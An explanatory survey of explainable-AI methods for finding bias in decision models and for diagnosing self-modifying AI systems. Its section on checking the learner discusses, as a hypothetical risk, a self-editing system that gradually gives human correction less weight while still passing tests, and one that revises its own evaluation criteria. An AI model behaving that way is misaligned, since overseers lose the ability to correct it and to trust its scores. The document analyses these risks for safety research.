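# Explainable AI for finding bias and diagnosing systems that modify themselves

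## What transparency is expected to do for bias and for systems that change

Explainable AI is a field that develops methods for understanding how AI systems reach their outputs. Some methods produce models simple enough for a person to read, and others explain models that nobody can read. Supporters often say that explanations are required for finding bias in automated decisions and for working out what went wrong in a system that changes itself. Bias here means a systematic shift in decisions caused by some attribute of the input, whether or not the shift is unfair. For example, a bank that lends less to people with large debts is biased in this sense, but few would object to it.

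A hypothetical lender uses a model that takes twenty facts about an applicant, including income, debts, missed payments and postcode, and estimates the chance that the applicant will repay. The lender approves anyone who scores 0.80 or more. In March, it rejects an applicant who scores 0.77. In June, it retrains the model on three more months of repayment records. The applicant then reapplies with the same twenty facts, scores 0.83 and gets the loan.

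The March model may have been biased against her even though the lender never asked for her race. The lender did ask for her postcode, which in a segregated city is a proxy for race, meaning an input that carries information about it. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) points out that AI systems can easily reconstruct sensitive attributes from other data, such as shopping patterns or use of healthcare. A lender that wants to test for proxies therefore has to record race somewhere, if only for the test.

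If a check finds a gap between groups, the gap may have any of several causes listed in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019). The scoring rule may use the protected attribute directly, or it may predict badly. The designers' choice of inputs, or of the outcome to predict, may put one group at a disadvantage. The gap may also come from real differences in average outcomes between the groups, which originate outside the model. Each cause calls for a different repair, and some may require none from the lender.

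The applicant cannot tell whether the retraining before her June approval removed the influence of postcode or left it intact and raised everybody's score by 0.06. This problem is called update opacity. Any explanation she received in March is now of doubtful use. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that a person who hears that low income decided a rejection will reasonably expect a higher income to change the result, but that expectation depends on the model staying the same.

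There are three things to find out: whether a bias exists, what causes it, and whether those answers still hold after an update. Evidence on one may not help with the others. If the lender changed the postcode on a thousand March applications and counted how many decisions flipped, it would learn whether postcode affects decisions, but not whether the effect comes from the old loan records or the choice of outcome. It would also have to repeat the test in June to learn whether the result still held.

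### Weights, activations and why nobody can read them

Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two algorithms that people tend to confuse, the trainer and the screener. The trainer is ordinary code that people write. It takes records of past loans and produces the screener, which no person writes and which scores new applicants.

The trainer adjusts the model's weights. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) likens each weight to a knob that an optimiser turns after an engineer has chosen the network's design, the data and the loss (a number that measures how wrong the predictions are). The usual method is gradient descent. The trainer takes a batch of past loans, calculates in which direction a small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this with the next batch, often many thousands of times.

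In a common design, each unit of the network multiplies every number it receives by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. It passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative, and this output is called its activation. In a lending network, the weights stay the same until somebody changes them, while the activations vary from applicant to applicant. A small lending network with 20 inputs, two layers of 100 units and one output has 12,301 adjustable numbers, none of which corresponds to a rule like "reject people from this postcode". Postcode affects the output through a hundred weights in the first layer and everything downstream of them, and its effect can depend on the other 19 inputs.

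Kleinberg and colleagues state the limit more strongly. They say that one must run an algorithm to know what it will do, and that the obstacle is mathematical impossibility as well as the limits of human understanding. This applies to programs in general, though particular programs, such as a short list of rules, can still be easy to read.

Researchers have begun testing whether AI systems can read a network's weights where people cannot. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of some small image classifiers as plain text, about 125,000 numbers each, with no tools and no way to run the networks. The model did well at local arithmetic, and worked out that one network had stopped after about three training updates. On networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it found the pattern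 in the last layer that separates vehicles from animals. But it also named CIFAR-10 for networks trained on pictures of fast food. When Ahmed shuffled the order of the outputs, the model still found the split but was wrong about every pair of classes it interpreted. It seems to have supplied the meanings from its memory of a famous dataset. These were mostly single runs with one model, and the research that prompted them had more favourable results. Takehi and colleagues, whose report Ahmed summarises, found that GPT-6 Astra could name the game that a small network had learned to play. However, it could not tell which of two language models was sycophantic until it could inspect their attention patterns as well as their weights, and those patterns arise only when a model runs. *WeightBench* (2026), which tests both reading and editing weights, also finds that the ability is at an early stage.

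### Transparency, interpretability, explanation

Writers on the subject use these words loosely. Transparency is best used to mean access to information about a system, namely its data, code, weights, records and changes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses it in roughly this way. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reserves the word for models whose internal logic is fully visible and comprehensible. The looser sense is useful because it keeps transparency separate from interpretability, the degree to which a person can follow how a system turns inputs into outputs. The invented lender could make its model transparent by publishing all 12,301 numbers and still leave everyone as puzzled as before.

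An explanation is an account of why a system produced a particular output. Doshi-Velez and colleagues say it should let an observer determine how much a given input influenced the result. They stress that this does not require knowing how the system works internally, just as an explanation from a person does not require knowledge of their neurons. A company could therefore explain a decision while keeping its model secret. Many explanations are post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after training. Because the method is separate from the model, its explanations can misdescribe it.

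Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what caused the model's output. It has legal weight in the United States, where a creditor that turns down an applicant must send a notice listing the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine how researchers measure it and show that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Let s(x) be the model's score for the decision in question. Three of the measures are:

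- Sufficiency: s(x) minus the score when the model sees only the inputs that the explanation names. A small difference counts as faithful.
- Comprehensiveness: s(x) minus the score when the model sees everything except those inputs. A large difference counts as faithful.
- Infidelity: the average squared gap between the change in score that the explanation predicts, when someone alters the inputs, and the change that actually occurs. A small gap counts as faithful.

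Suppose the lender's March model rejected anyone with an income below a certain line and anyone from certain postcodes, and the applicant fell under both rules. An explanation that names only income passes the sufficiency test, since low income alone is enough for a rejection, but it fails the comprehensiveness test, since the model would still reject her for her postcode if income were ignored. Someone looking for bias needs the comprehensiveness test, because it shows that the explanation left something out, in this case the postcode. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, and that the choice of measure has to depend partly on how the explanation will be used.

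One problem with deleting inputs is that an application with no income on it may be unlike anything in the model's training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this in its definition, which requires explanations to predict the effects of interventions within a stated tolerance and limits the interventions to kinds that training prepared the model for. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a more practical standard, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs.

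### The main techniques

The simplest course is to use a readable model from the start, such as a short decision tree or a scorecard that adds and subtracts points. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an undated guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends such models whenever possible but notes that more complex ones are often more accurate.

Feature attribution works on models of any kind. It scores how much each input contributed to one output, so the rejected applicant might see minus 0.05 for income and minus 0.01 for postcode. One popular method, LIME, fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour on inputs close to the applicant's. Another, SHAP, uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.

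The reasoning a language model writes before its answer, called its chain of thought, looks like an easier way to explain the answer because it needs no extra method and reads like an ordinary justification. However, it is not guaranteed to match the computation that produced the answer.

Other techniques examine the network's internal activations. A probe is a small classifier that tries to predict a concept, such as an applicant's race, from the activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it. A direction is a pattern in the activations that represents a concept. Researchers can add or remove it and see whether the output changes. Ahmed cites earlier work in which a single direction controlled whether a language model refused a request.

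A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of a very large number, in the hope that a person can label each feature. Its aim is wider than a probe's because nobody has to name the concept of interest in advance. Both tools need access to activations, which usually requires the cooperation of whoever runs the model. An outsider who can only submit applications and read the results can use only attribution, stated reasoning and simple experiments.

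### How far a system can change itself

The lender's retraining is the mildest case. Staff decide when to retrain, on which records, and whether to release the result. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026) grades systems on five levels of self-improvement, and the lender's system is at the lowest, where every change comes from outside. Language models are also static by default. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* describes them as unable to adapt their own parameters to new tasks.

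Under continual learning, the weights keep changing while the system is in service. The lender's model would update every night on the day's repayments, so there would be no single June version to compare with the March version.

A model can also train on material it produced, which *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls model evolution. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, distinguish between models that learn from examples they generate and models that learn from their own grading of answers. Either way, a bias in the model's outputs can enter its later training data.

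Agents can change without any training. An agent is a language model that pursues a task through tools such as a browser or a code editor. Ren and colleagues call the instructions, memory, tools and control logic around the model a scaffold, and they describe changes to it as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model's weights. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes an agent that studies the logs of earlier tasks, attributes failures to parts of the scaffold, and rewrites the instructions, tool descriptions, permission rules or tests under which later agents work. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code, is a well-known system of this general kind.

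Some systems go further and edit the procedure by which they improve. Pu and colleagues express this with two equations:

hₜ₊₁ = A(Bₜ, hₜ, Eₜ₊₁)

(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

Here h is whatever carries out the task, B is the set of choices that govern how h learns, and U is the procedure that revises those choices. A is the learning process, E is new experience, and F is feedback. In most machine learning, only h changes. In recursive self-improvement, U appears on both sides of the second equation, so the procedure helps produce its own successor.

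One example is a coding agent that keeps submitting untested work. It could add a standing instruction to run tests first, which changes h. It could change the rule that picks its training examples so that more of them show this mistake and its correction, which changes B. Or it could change U by replacing the method it uses to adjust such rules, for example by searching over several candidate rules instead of making one adjustment from a count of failures. A reminder that lasts for a single task doesn't count as self-modification, because only lasting changes do.

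Self-modifying systems are older than language models. According to Ren and colleagues, the EURISKO program of the early 1980s could modify its own problem-solving rules, though it relied on its user to remove the bad ones.

When a system edits its instructions, memories or code, it leaves text that an investigator can read later. The self-editing agent in *Ouroboros* (2026) keeps its changes in Git, a standard tool for tracking versions of code, so that people can inspect and reverse them. Retraining, continual learning and training on a model's own outputs produce new numerical weights, and readable records of the data and the trainer exist only if somebody kept them. The size of a change to the weights is a poor guide to its importance. Ahmed describes work by Takehi and colleagues in which editing 0.016% of a small language model's weights raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9%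 to 48.1%.

Text edits and weight changes cannot always be separated, either. When the coding agent rewrites its rule for choosing training examples, the edit is plain text, but it affects behaviour through the next model's weights. Even with stored text, an investigator has to establish which memories were active, whether the agent retrieved them and whether it used them, as Pu and colleagues note. They also discuss adapters, small sets of extra weights that a system can load and unload. An investigator can switch an adapter off and see what changes, but not after someone has merged it into the main weights.

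### "No explanation, no detection" and its rival

The strong claim for explainable AI is that nobody can establish whether a system is biased without an explanation of its decisions. *What explainable AI is, why it matters* comes close to this claim, arguing that a system that rejects a loan must explain its reasoning to ensure that its decisions are not biased or arbitrary. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) defends a narrower version, that explanations of single decisions can reveal proxy discrimination that aggregate statistics miss. For example, a lender could approve two groups at equal rates overall while rejecting some members of one group because of their postcode, if a different bias offset those rejections.

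For systems that change themselves, the claim is that reviewers cannot diagnose a failure unless they understand the change that caused it. Pu and colleagues say that reviewers must be able to identify what changed and why the system accepted the change, and that tests of explanations need to be repeated on later versions of the system.

The rival approach is to test the outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that proving discrimination does not require reading the code, because investigators can examine the training data and probe the outputs, neither of which is possible with a human decision-maker. Their condition is that the law must require companies to store all the components, including the training data, and open them to examination. This still demands transparency, but in the form of records and access rather than an account of the model's reasoning. Outside auditors need less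 access. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes researchers who feed artificial inputs and user accounts into a system and study the outputs, a valuable but slow method.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues see a use for both explanations and statistics. They say some kinds of discrimination show up only in aggregate, so explaining a single case would not reveal them. But statistics cannot establish blame for a particular decision, which is what a rejected applicant wants to know.

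Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an explanation. An investigator can run a counterfactual test by changing only the race on a loan application and running the model again. Doshi-Velez and colleagues count the result as an explanation, and a legally sufficient one. Kleinberg and colleagues would call this probing the outputs. If every such test is an explanation, the strong claim is close to true by definition. Evidence can settle the claim if "explanation" means attributions, stated reasoning or a look at the activations. The question is then whether these find biases that a direct test of the decisions would miss. Research has not always framed the question this way, perhaps because, according to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the study of fair outcomes and the study of explanations developed as largely independent fields.

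Explanations are probably most useful for finding bias that nobody suspects. A counterfactual test requires someone to choose which attribute to change, whereas an attribution covers all twenty inputs, including any the lender never thought to check. Outcome testing has an advantage when the model changes, because the lender can run the March tests on the June version without knowing what happened to the weights, although it would have to rerun them every morning if the model learned every night.

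## What can be proved about explanations

How reliably attributions reveal an unsuspected bias is partly a mathematical question. SHAP, for example, uses a formula that mathematicians have studied since the 1950s. Theorems are also relevant to systems that modify themselves, because some are designed to adopt a new version only after a check or proof shows that it is better.

### Sharing credit between postcode and race

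To see how Shapley values work, suppose that players join a team one at a time, and each arrival changes what the team earns. A player's Shapley value is the average change that the player brings, taken over every possible order of arrival:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

Here n is the number of players, R runs over all n! orders of the players, S_R is the group that comes before player i in order R, and v(S) is what a group S earns. For a model, the players are the inputs, and v(S) is the average output given only the inputs in S. The credits then add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output.

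The formula does not specify how to fill in the missing inputs, and the choice can change the answer. In an example adapted from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), a lender records postcode and race, each as 0 or 1. The city is so segregated that both are 0 for half the population and both are 1 for the other half. The lender's model outputs the postcode and ignores race. For an applicant with 1 on both, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two inputs.

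Independent filling draws a missing input's value at random from the whole population. Conditional filling infers that value from the known input, so an applicant whose race is 1 always gets postcode 1.

| Known inputs | Average output, independent filling | Average output, conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Postcode only | 1 | 1 |
| Race only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

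Under independent filling, race adds nothing whether it comes first or second, so postcode gets a credit of 0.5 and race gets 0. Under conditional filling, whichever input comes first adds the whole 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average credit of 0.25 over the two orders.

"Does the model use race?" therefore has two defensible answers. Editing the race field never changes the output, so in one sense the model does not use race, but race predicts the output perfectly, so in another sense it does. An investigator needs the first answer to understand how the rule works and the second to understand whom it affects. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders refuse loans to certain neighbourhoods and thereby to a racial group. An investigator who checked only whether the model read the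 race field would miss redlining.

Researchers disagree about which method to use. Janzing and colleagues favour independent filling because they want to explain the program, and only the values fed into a program can affect its output. The usual objection is that independent filling tests the model on people who do not exist (in this example, applicants with postcode 1 and race 0). A complex model's output for such people may be arbitrary. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional filling in risk management for this reason.

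In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) think the choice between independent and conditional filling depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, then reset hypothetical applicants' highest-ranked inputs to the average. Predicted risk fell far more when independent filling was used to rank the inputs, because conditional filling can credit inputs that the model does not use. In another test, they left body mass index out of a model of five-year mortality, and conditional filling still gave it credit. They suggest that this could expose hidden dependence on a sensitive attribute, but add that an ordinary correlation analysis could too.

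Conditional filling can also fail to show whether a model uses race directly or through a proxy. If the lender's model output race instead of postcode, the credits would still be 0.25 and 0.25. A retrained model could therefore switch from one to the other without any change in its decisions or credits. The credits would show that outcomes follow race, but comparing the average output for the two races would show the same thing with less work.

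*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs by importance can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. In the segregated city, a model that reads postcode and a model that reads race make identical decisions, but a faithful ranking has to change when the lender swaps one for the other. The lender's March and June rankings could therefore differ on postcode even if every decision stayed the same. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two inputs unranked.

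### When attributions do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a result that does not need correlated inputs. Their paper, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, covers every attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness: the credits add up to the model's output for this person minus its average output over a baseline, meaning a set of comparison cases such as the training data.
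- Linearity: if the model is just a sum of separate functions, one per input, then each input's credit depends only on its own function.

SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight path from a baseline case to the person in question.

Suppose a user sees the credits and has to decide which of two behaviours the model shows near this person, for example whether the score rises or falls with income. Specificity is the chance of a correct answer when the first behaviour is the true one, and sensitivity is the chance when the second is, each measured on the model that is worst for the user. The theorem is that

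specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A user who ignores the credits and tosses a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so in the worst case the credits are no more useful than a coin toss.

To see why, suppose the lender scored people on income alone. Completeness would then force the credit for income to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If both scores are 0.77, the credit is zero. The score could still rise or fall steeply with income around this applicant, because the average depends mostly on people with other incomes. The full proof shows that for any behaviour near the applicant and any value of the credit, some model has both.

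The theorem assumes that the input varies continuously in a range around the person's value, and that some of the baseline lies outside that range. It also assumes that the family of models can combine the chosen local behaviour with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would extend to discrete inputs with more than a few values. It does not cover a race field with only two values, like the one in the segregated city.

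They apply the theorem to two common tasks. The first is recourse, which here means working out whether a person should raise or lower an input to get a better result. The second is finding spurious features, which means telling whether a model responds to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Checking for a proxy is much like the second task. If the lender's model took average local house prices as an input, a credit of zero for that input would not show that the model ignored it.

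A worst-case theorem does not show whether attributions work on the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one about credit approval. They compared the attributions with how the outputs changed when they varied the inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input being explained, including LIME and the plain gradient of the output, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

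Several things remain possible. Most attribution methods describe linear models correctly, and the slope is enough for very small changes. A user can also query the model directly, by changing an input at random and watching the output. If the output can change no faster than a known rate L, the chance of detecting an effect of size ε within a distance δ after n tries is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and the test never raises a false alarm. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five tries give a 92% chance. The lender could check all twenty inputs for one applicant, one at a time, with about a hundred queries. Effects that appear only when several inputs change together are much harder to find, and Bilodeau and colleagues put the cost for ten inputs at about 20,000 queries. Even so, once somebody has a specific question about a model, asking the model directly looks better than reading the answer off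 an attribution.

### One network, many explanations

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside a network to try to recover the algorithm it has learned. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation of a network can meet the field's standards. They trained a network to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. With only two hidden layers of three units each, the network was small enough for them to check every circuit, meaning every part of it that might compute XOR on its own.

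The researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. On average, they could label the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, in 536 consistent ways. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where the activations tracked the algorithm's steps, even when the researchers intervened on those activations. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 such matches.

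The median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one. These are toy networks, and the problem may fade in large language models, though Méloux and colleagues think anyone who expects this should show why. In a larger network that classifies handwritten digits as zeros or ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

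Having several explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or steer a model, but when someone is looking for bias, the choice between them can decide whether the model is judged biased. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine article. In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that triggers the masculine article could represent "doctor", in which case the model infers gender from profession, or "male", in which case it merely expresses a gender it has already identified. The training data cannot distinguish these explanations, just as the lender's data could not separate postcode from race. Testing the model on a sentence about a female doctor could distinguish them, but internal explanations might have seemed to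 make such tests of behaviour on new inputs unnecessary.

### Rice's theorem and automatic approval

Ideally, a checker would approve a self-modifying system's good changes and block its bad ones. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, covers properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. People sometimes cite this theorem as proof that building such a checker is hopeless.

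Rice's theorem rules out a single checker for all programs, but it is still possible to verify a particular program, or to build a checker that handles many programs and returns "unknown" for the rest. A program that rejects every applicant under 18 and does nothing else is easy to verify. The lender's network is harder to verify because there are so many possible applications. Rice's theorem is not the obstacle, because the network performs a fixed number of operations on each application and then stops.

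*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) works out what the theorem means for self-modification. It considers a gate, a program that accepts or rejects each proposed new version and always finishes. No gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. A new version could run the gate on its own code, then perform badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either verdict would be wrong. The researchers concede that this part is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They extend it to gates that make random choices and to programs that need to find only one improvement in a list of proposals, but the result does not cover human reviewers.

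Guarantees are possible again if the gate tests a limited number of proposals under a time limit. The troublesome program would have to run the whole gate, which takes longer than the limit, so it could not finish in time to score. However, the guarantee covers only the test score. Suppose a system solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly to count, so its test score is 0. Each update makes it fast enough on one task but makes it fail another. After five updates, its test score has risen to 5, but it can solve only five tasks at any speed. Every update passes the gate, without anyone trying to cheat it. Moser and colleagues recommend retesting occasionally with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

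### The Gödel machine

Another approach is to accept only changes that come with a proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine and a proof searcher. It also contains axioms about its hardware, its own initial code, its environment, the resources that computing uses, and a utility function that measures future success. The searcher runs programs that write proofs until one proves that switching to new code has higher utility than continuing with the old code. The machine then switches to the new code, which may replace any part of the old code, including the searcher.

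If the system did not switch, it would keep searching for better rewrites. The proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting for any rewrite the search might find later. For this reason, Schmidhuber calls the change globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent.

The design has been hard to use. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, so the machine has to pass up some real improvements. Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many. The search can also be very slow, because the bound on its running time is inversely proportional to the starting probability of the program that writes the proof. A program of twelve instructions, each drawn from ten equally likely ones, has a probability of one in a trillion.

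An even more basic difficulty is that a proof requires somebody to write axioms for the environment, while the benefits of changing a learning system usually show up only in noisy test results. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with statistical evidence of improvement and limits the risk of wrong acceptances over the whole series of changes. Its experiments use numerical simulations and synthetic data. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) notes that other agents, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, have improved their benchmark scores by editing their own code without proving anything.

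A working Gödel machine would have a reason for each change, which would help an investigator, but the reason would concern only utility. If the utility function rewarded only accurate predictions of repayment, the machine might prove that rewriting itself to rely more heavily on postcode would increase utility.

### Proofs about small transformers

Researchers have made more progress with proofs about particular trained networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models. The researchers trained each one to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and each bound applies to accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

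The obvious proof runs the network on every input, but the computation required grows very quickly as inputs get longer. The researchers therefore worked out how the networks solve the task. A network attends far more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. The researchers used this explanation to write shorter proofs that skip most cases and assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out.

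| Proof | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The low guarantee in the last row reflects how much the explanation fails to capture; the networks do not get 30% of inputs wrong. Among proofs of the same length, networks that matched the explanation more closely tended to get better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade mechanistic explanations from any source, since a good explanation should allow a short proof of a strong guarantee.

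The main obstacle is small parts of a network that remain unexplained. A proof has to assume that their errors combine in the worst possible way, so it can guarantee almost nothing even when the actual errors are tiny. The networks studied had a single layer and lacked some standard components of language models, and the proofs led to no major new insights into how the networks work.

Still, the method has an unusual advantage for systems that change. The reasoning in each proof holds for any weights in the same architecture, so after retraining, an engineer only has to rerun the calculation that depends on the weights. The resulting guarantee will be true even if the new network no longer works as the explanation describes, but the guaranteed accuracy will probably drop. Ordinary explanations come with no such sign that they are out of date. In principle, researchers could prove bounds on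 bias in the same way, though Gross and colleagues proved bounds only on accuracy.

### Checking the learner as well as the model

Rerunning a proof does not help if the system can change its architecture or how it learns. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that safety analysis of such a system has to cover its learning mechanisms, because tests of its current behaviour are weak evidence about the versions it will produce. They divide the system into what it can represent, how it updates, how it decides which edits to accept, what it remembers, and what it treats as reward. In their view, current safety methods deal mainly with memory and reward.

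The goal is to preserve teachability, the ability to keep learning from correction after any permitted series of self-edits. A learner that responds to both task reward and human correction might gradually edit itself to give correction less weight. It would keep getting better at its task and might pass all the usual tests, but each correction would change it less. A system might also discard internal features that it needs to represent a concept such as fairness. If the lender told such a system to stop penalising people from ten postcodes, it might treat them as ten exceptions and carry on penalising everyone else in the same position.

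If a system can keep enlarging the range of models it might become, it can eventually fit any finite set of corrections as special cases without learning the general rule behind them. Wang and colleagues say that general learning guarantees hold only if that range stays bounded.

Their evidence is thin so far, consisting of a small synthetic study and earlier findings that deep networks can lose the ability to learn from new data. They do not claim to have validated the argument on deployed systems. The argument also applies most strongly to systems that can edit their own learning rules, whereas many self-modifying agents change only their instructions or tools. But the basic point seems right. Pu and colleagues similarly argue that a change to the improvement mechanism may invalidate earlier checks, and that if the system also revises its evaluation criteria, a higher score may mean only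 that it is measuring something else.

Wang and colleagues propose, among other remedies, testing how strongly a system responds to a batch of corrections. The lender could correct the same ten postcodes in a copy of each new version, then check how this affected applicants from all the other postcodes.

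## Experiments with biases planted in classifiers

Researchers can measure how often explanations fail only if they already know what is wrong with the model. If an attribution method assigns high importance to postcode in a real lending model, the model may rely on postcode or the result may be a quirk of the method, and researchers have no known answer to check it against. They therefore plant the flaw themselves. They train a model to rely on a false cue, confirm that it does, and then test whether an explanation reveals it.

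### How to plant a cue

A false cue is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Such cues often turn up by accident. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, mention an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photo, and a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers. Accuracy scores tend not to reveal these flaws because test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same cue.

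To plant a cue, a researcher might take X-rays of children's hands, which doctors use to estimate the age of the bones, and paste a hospital's tag onto every image from the youngest group. A network trained on these images can identify that group by the tag alone. It might still ignore the tag, so the researcher has to check. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with what they call a spurious score:

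score = P[f(x + cue) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j]

Here f(x) is the group the model assigns to an untagged image x, and j is the group the cue goes with. The score is the share of images that move into group j when someone adds the tag. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as flawed if it scored above 0.85 for at least one cue, and clean if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and every group.

This is a counterfactual test, so the ground truth in these experiments comes from the method that competes with explanations. Anyone who already suspects the tag can run the same test, so the important question is whether explanations can reveal a cue that nobody suspects.

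### Known cues and unknown cues

Adebayo and colleagues used three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds. Their cues were a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background, which they classed as non-visible. They tested three kinds of explanation:

- Feature attribution produces a heatmap of the pixels that mattered. They tried the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation (which discards negative signals on the way back through the network).
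- Concept activation measures how far a concept chosen by the user affects the model's score for a group. In the version they used, TCAV, the user supplies images that show the concept, and a simple classifier finds the matching direction in the activations.
- Training point ranking estimates which training images had the most influence on the model's answer for a new image.

They compared heatmaps using a standard measure of visual similarity, and they regard scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the hospital tag. The highest score in each range in the table is from Guided Backpropagation.

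| Heatmaps compared | Ideal result | Bone age | Knee | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed model on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Clean model on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | Low | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Flawed against clean model, tagged images | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.45–0.69 | 0.59–0.73 |
| Flawed against clean model, untagged images | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

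The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the model used it, but they also highlighted it when the model did not use it, and for dogs the two results were almost the same. Highlighting on the tag is therefore weak evidence of bias.

The last row represents a reviewer who does not know about the cue and sees only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert this reviewer, but their scores are hard to interpret. Every method except Guided Backpropagation scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity on their scale, so the heatmaps of flawed and clean models did differ. However, a reviewer normally has no clean version of the model to compare with, and two clean models trained separately might differ just as much. For the blurred background, every attribution method performed poorly on every measure.

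TCAV found the tag and the stripes when the user supplied them as concepts, but not the blur. When the user supplied only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and particular finger joints, a statistical test could not distinguish the flawed model from the clean one. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. Training point ranking placed images containing the cue higher for flawed models, but a reviewer had to know what to look for. The top images also tended to belong to the correct group, which could make a flawed model look sound.

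In a separate study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible false cues. People who saw only the predictions gave the flawed model a median rating of 4, with or without the warning. Without the warning, the median was 3, the middle of the scale, for each of the three kinds of explanation. With the warning, it fell to 2 for people who saw TCAV explanations and stayed at 3 for the other two kinds.

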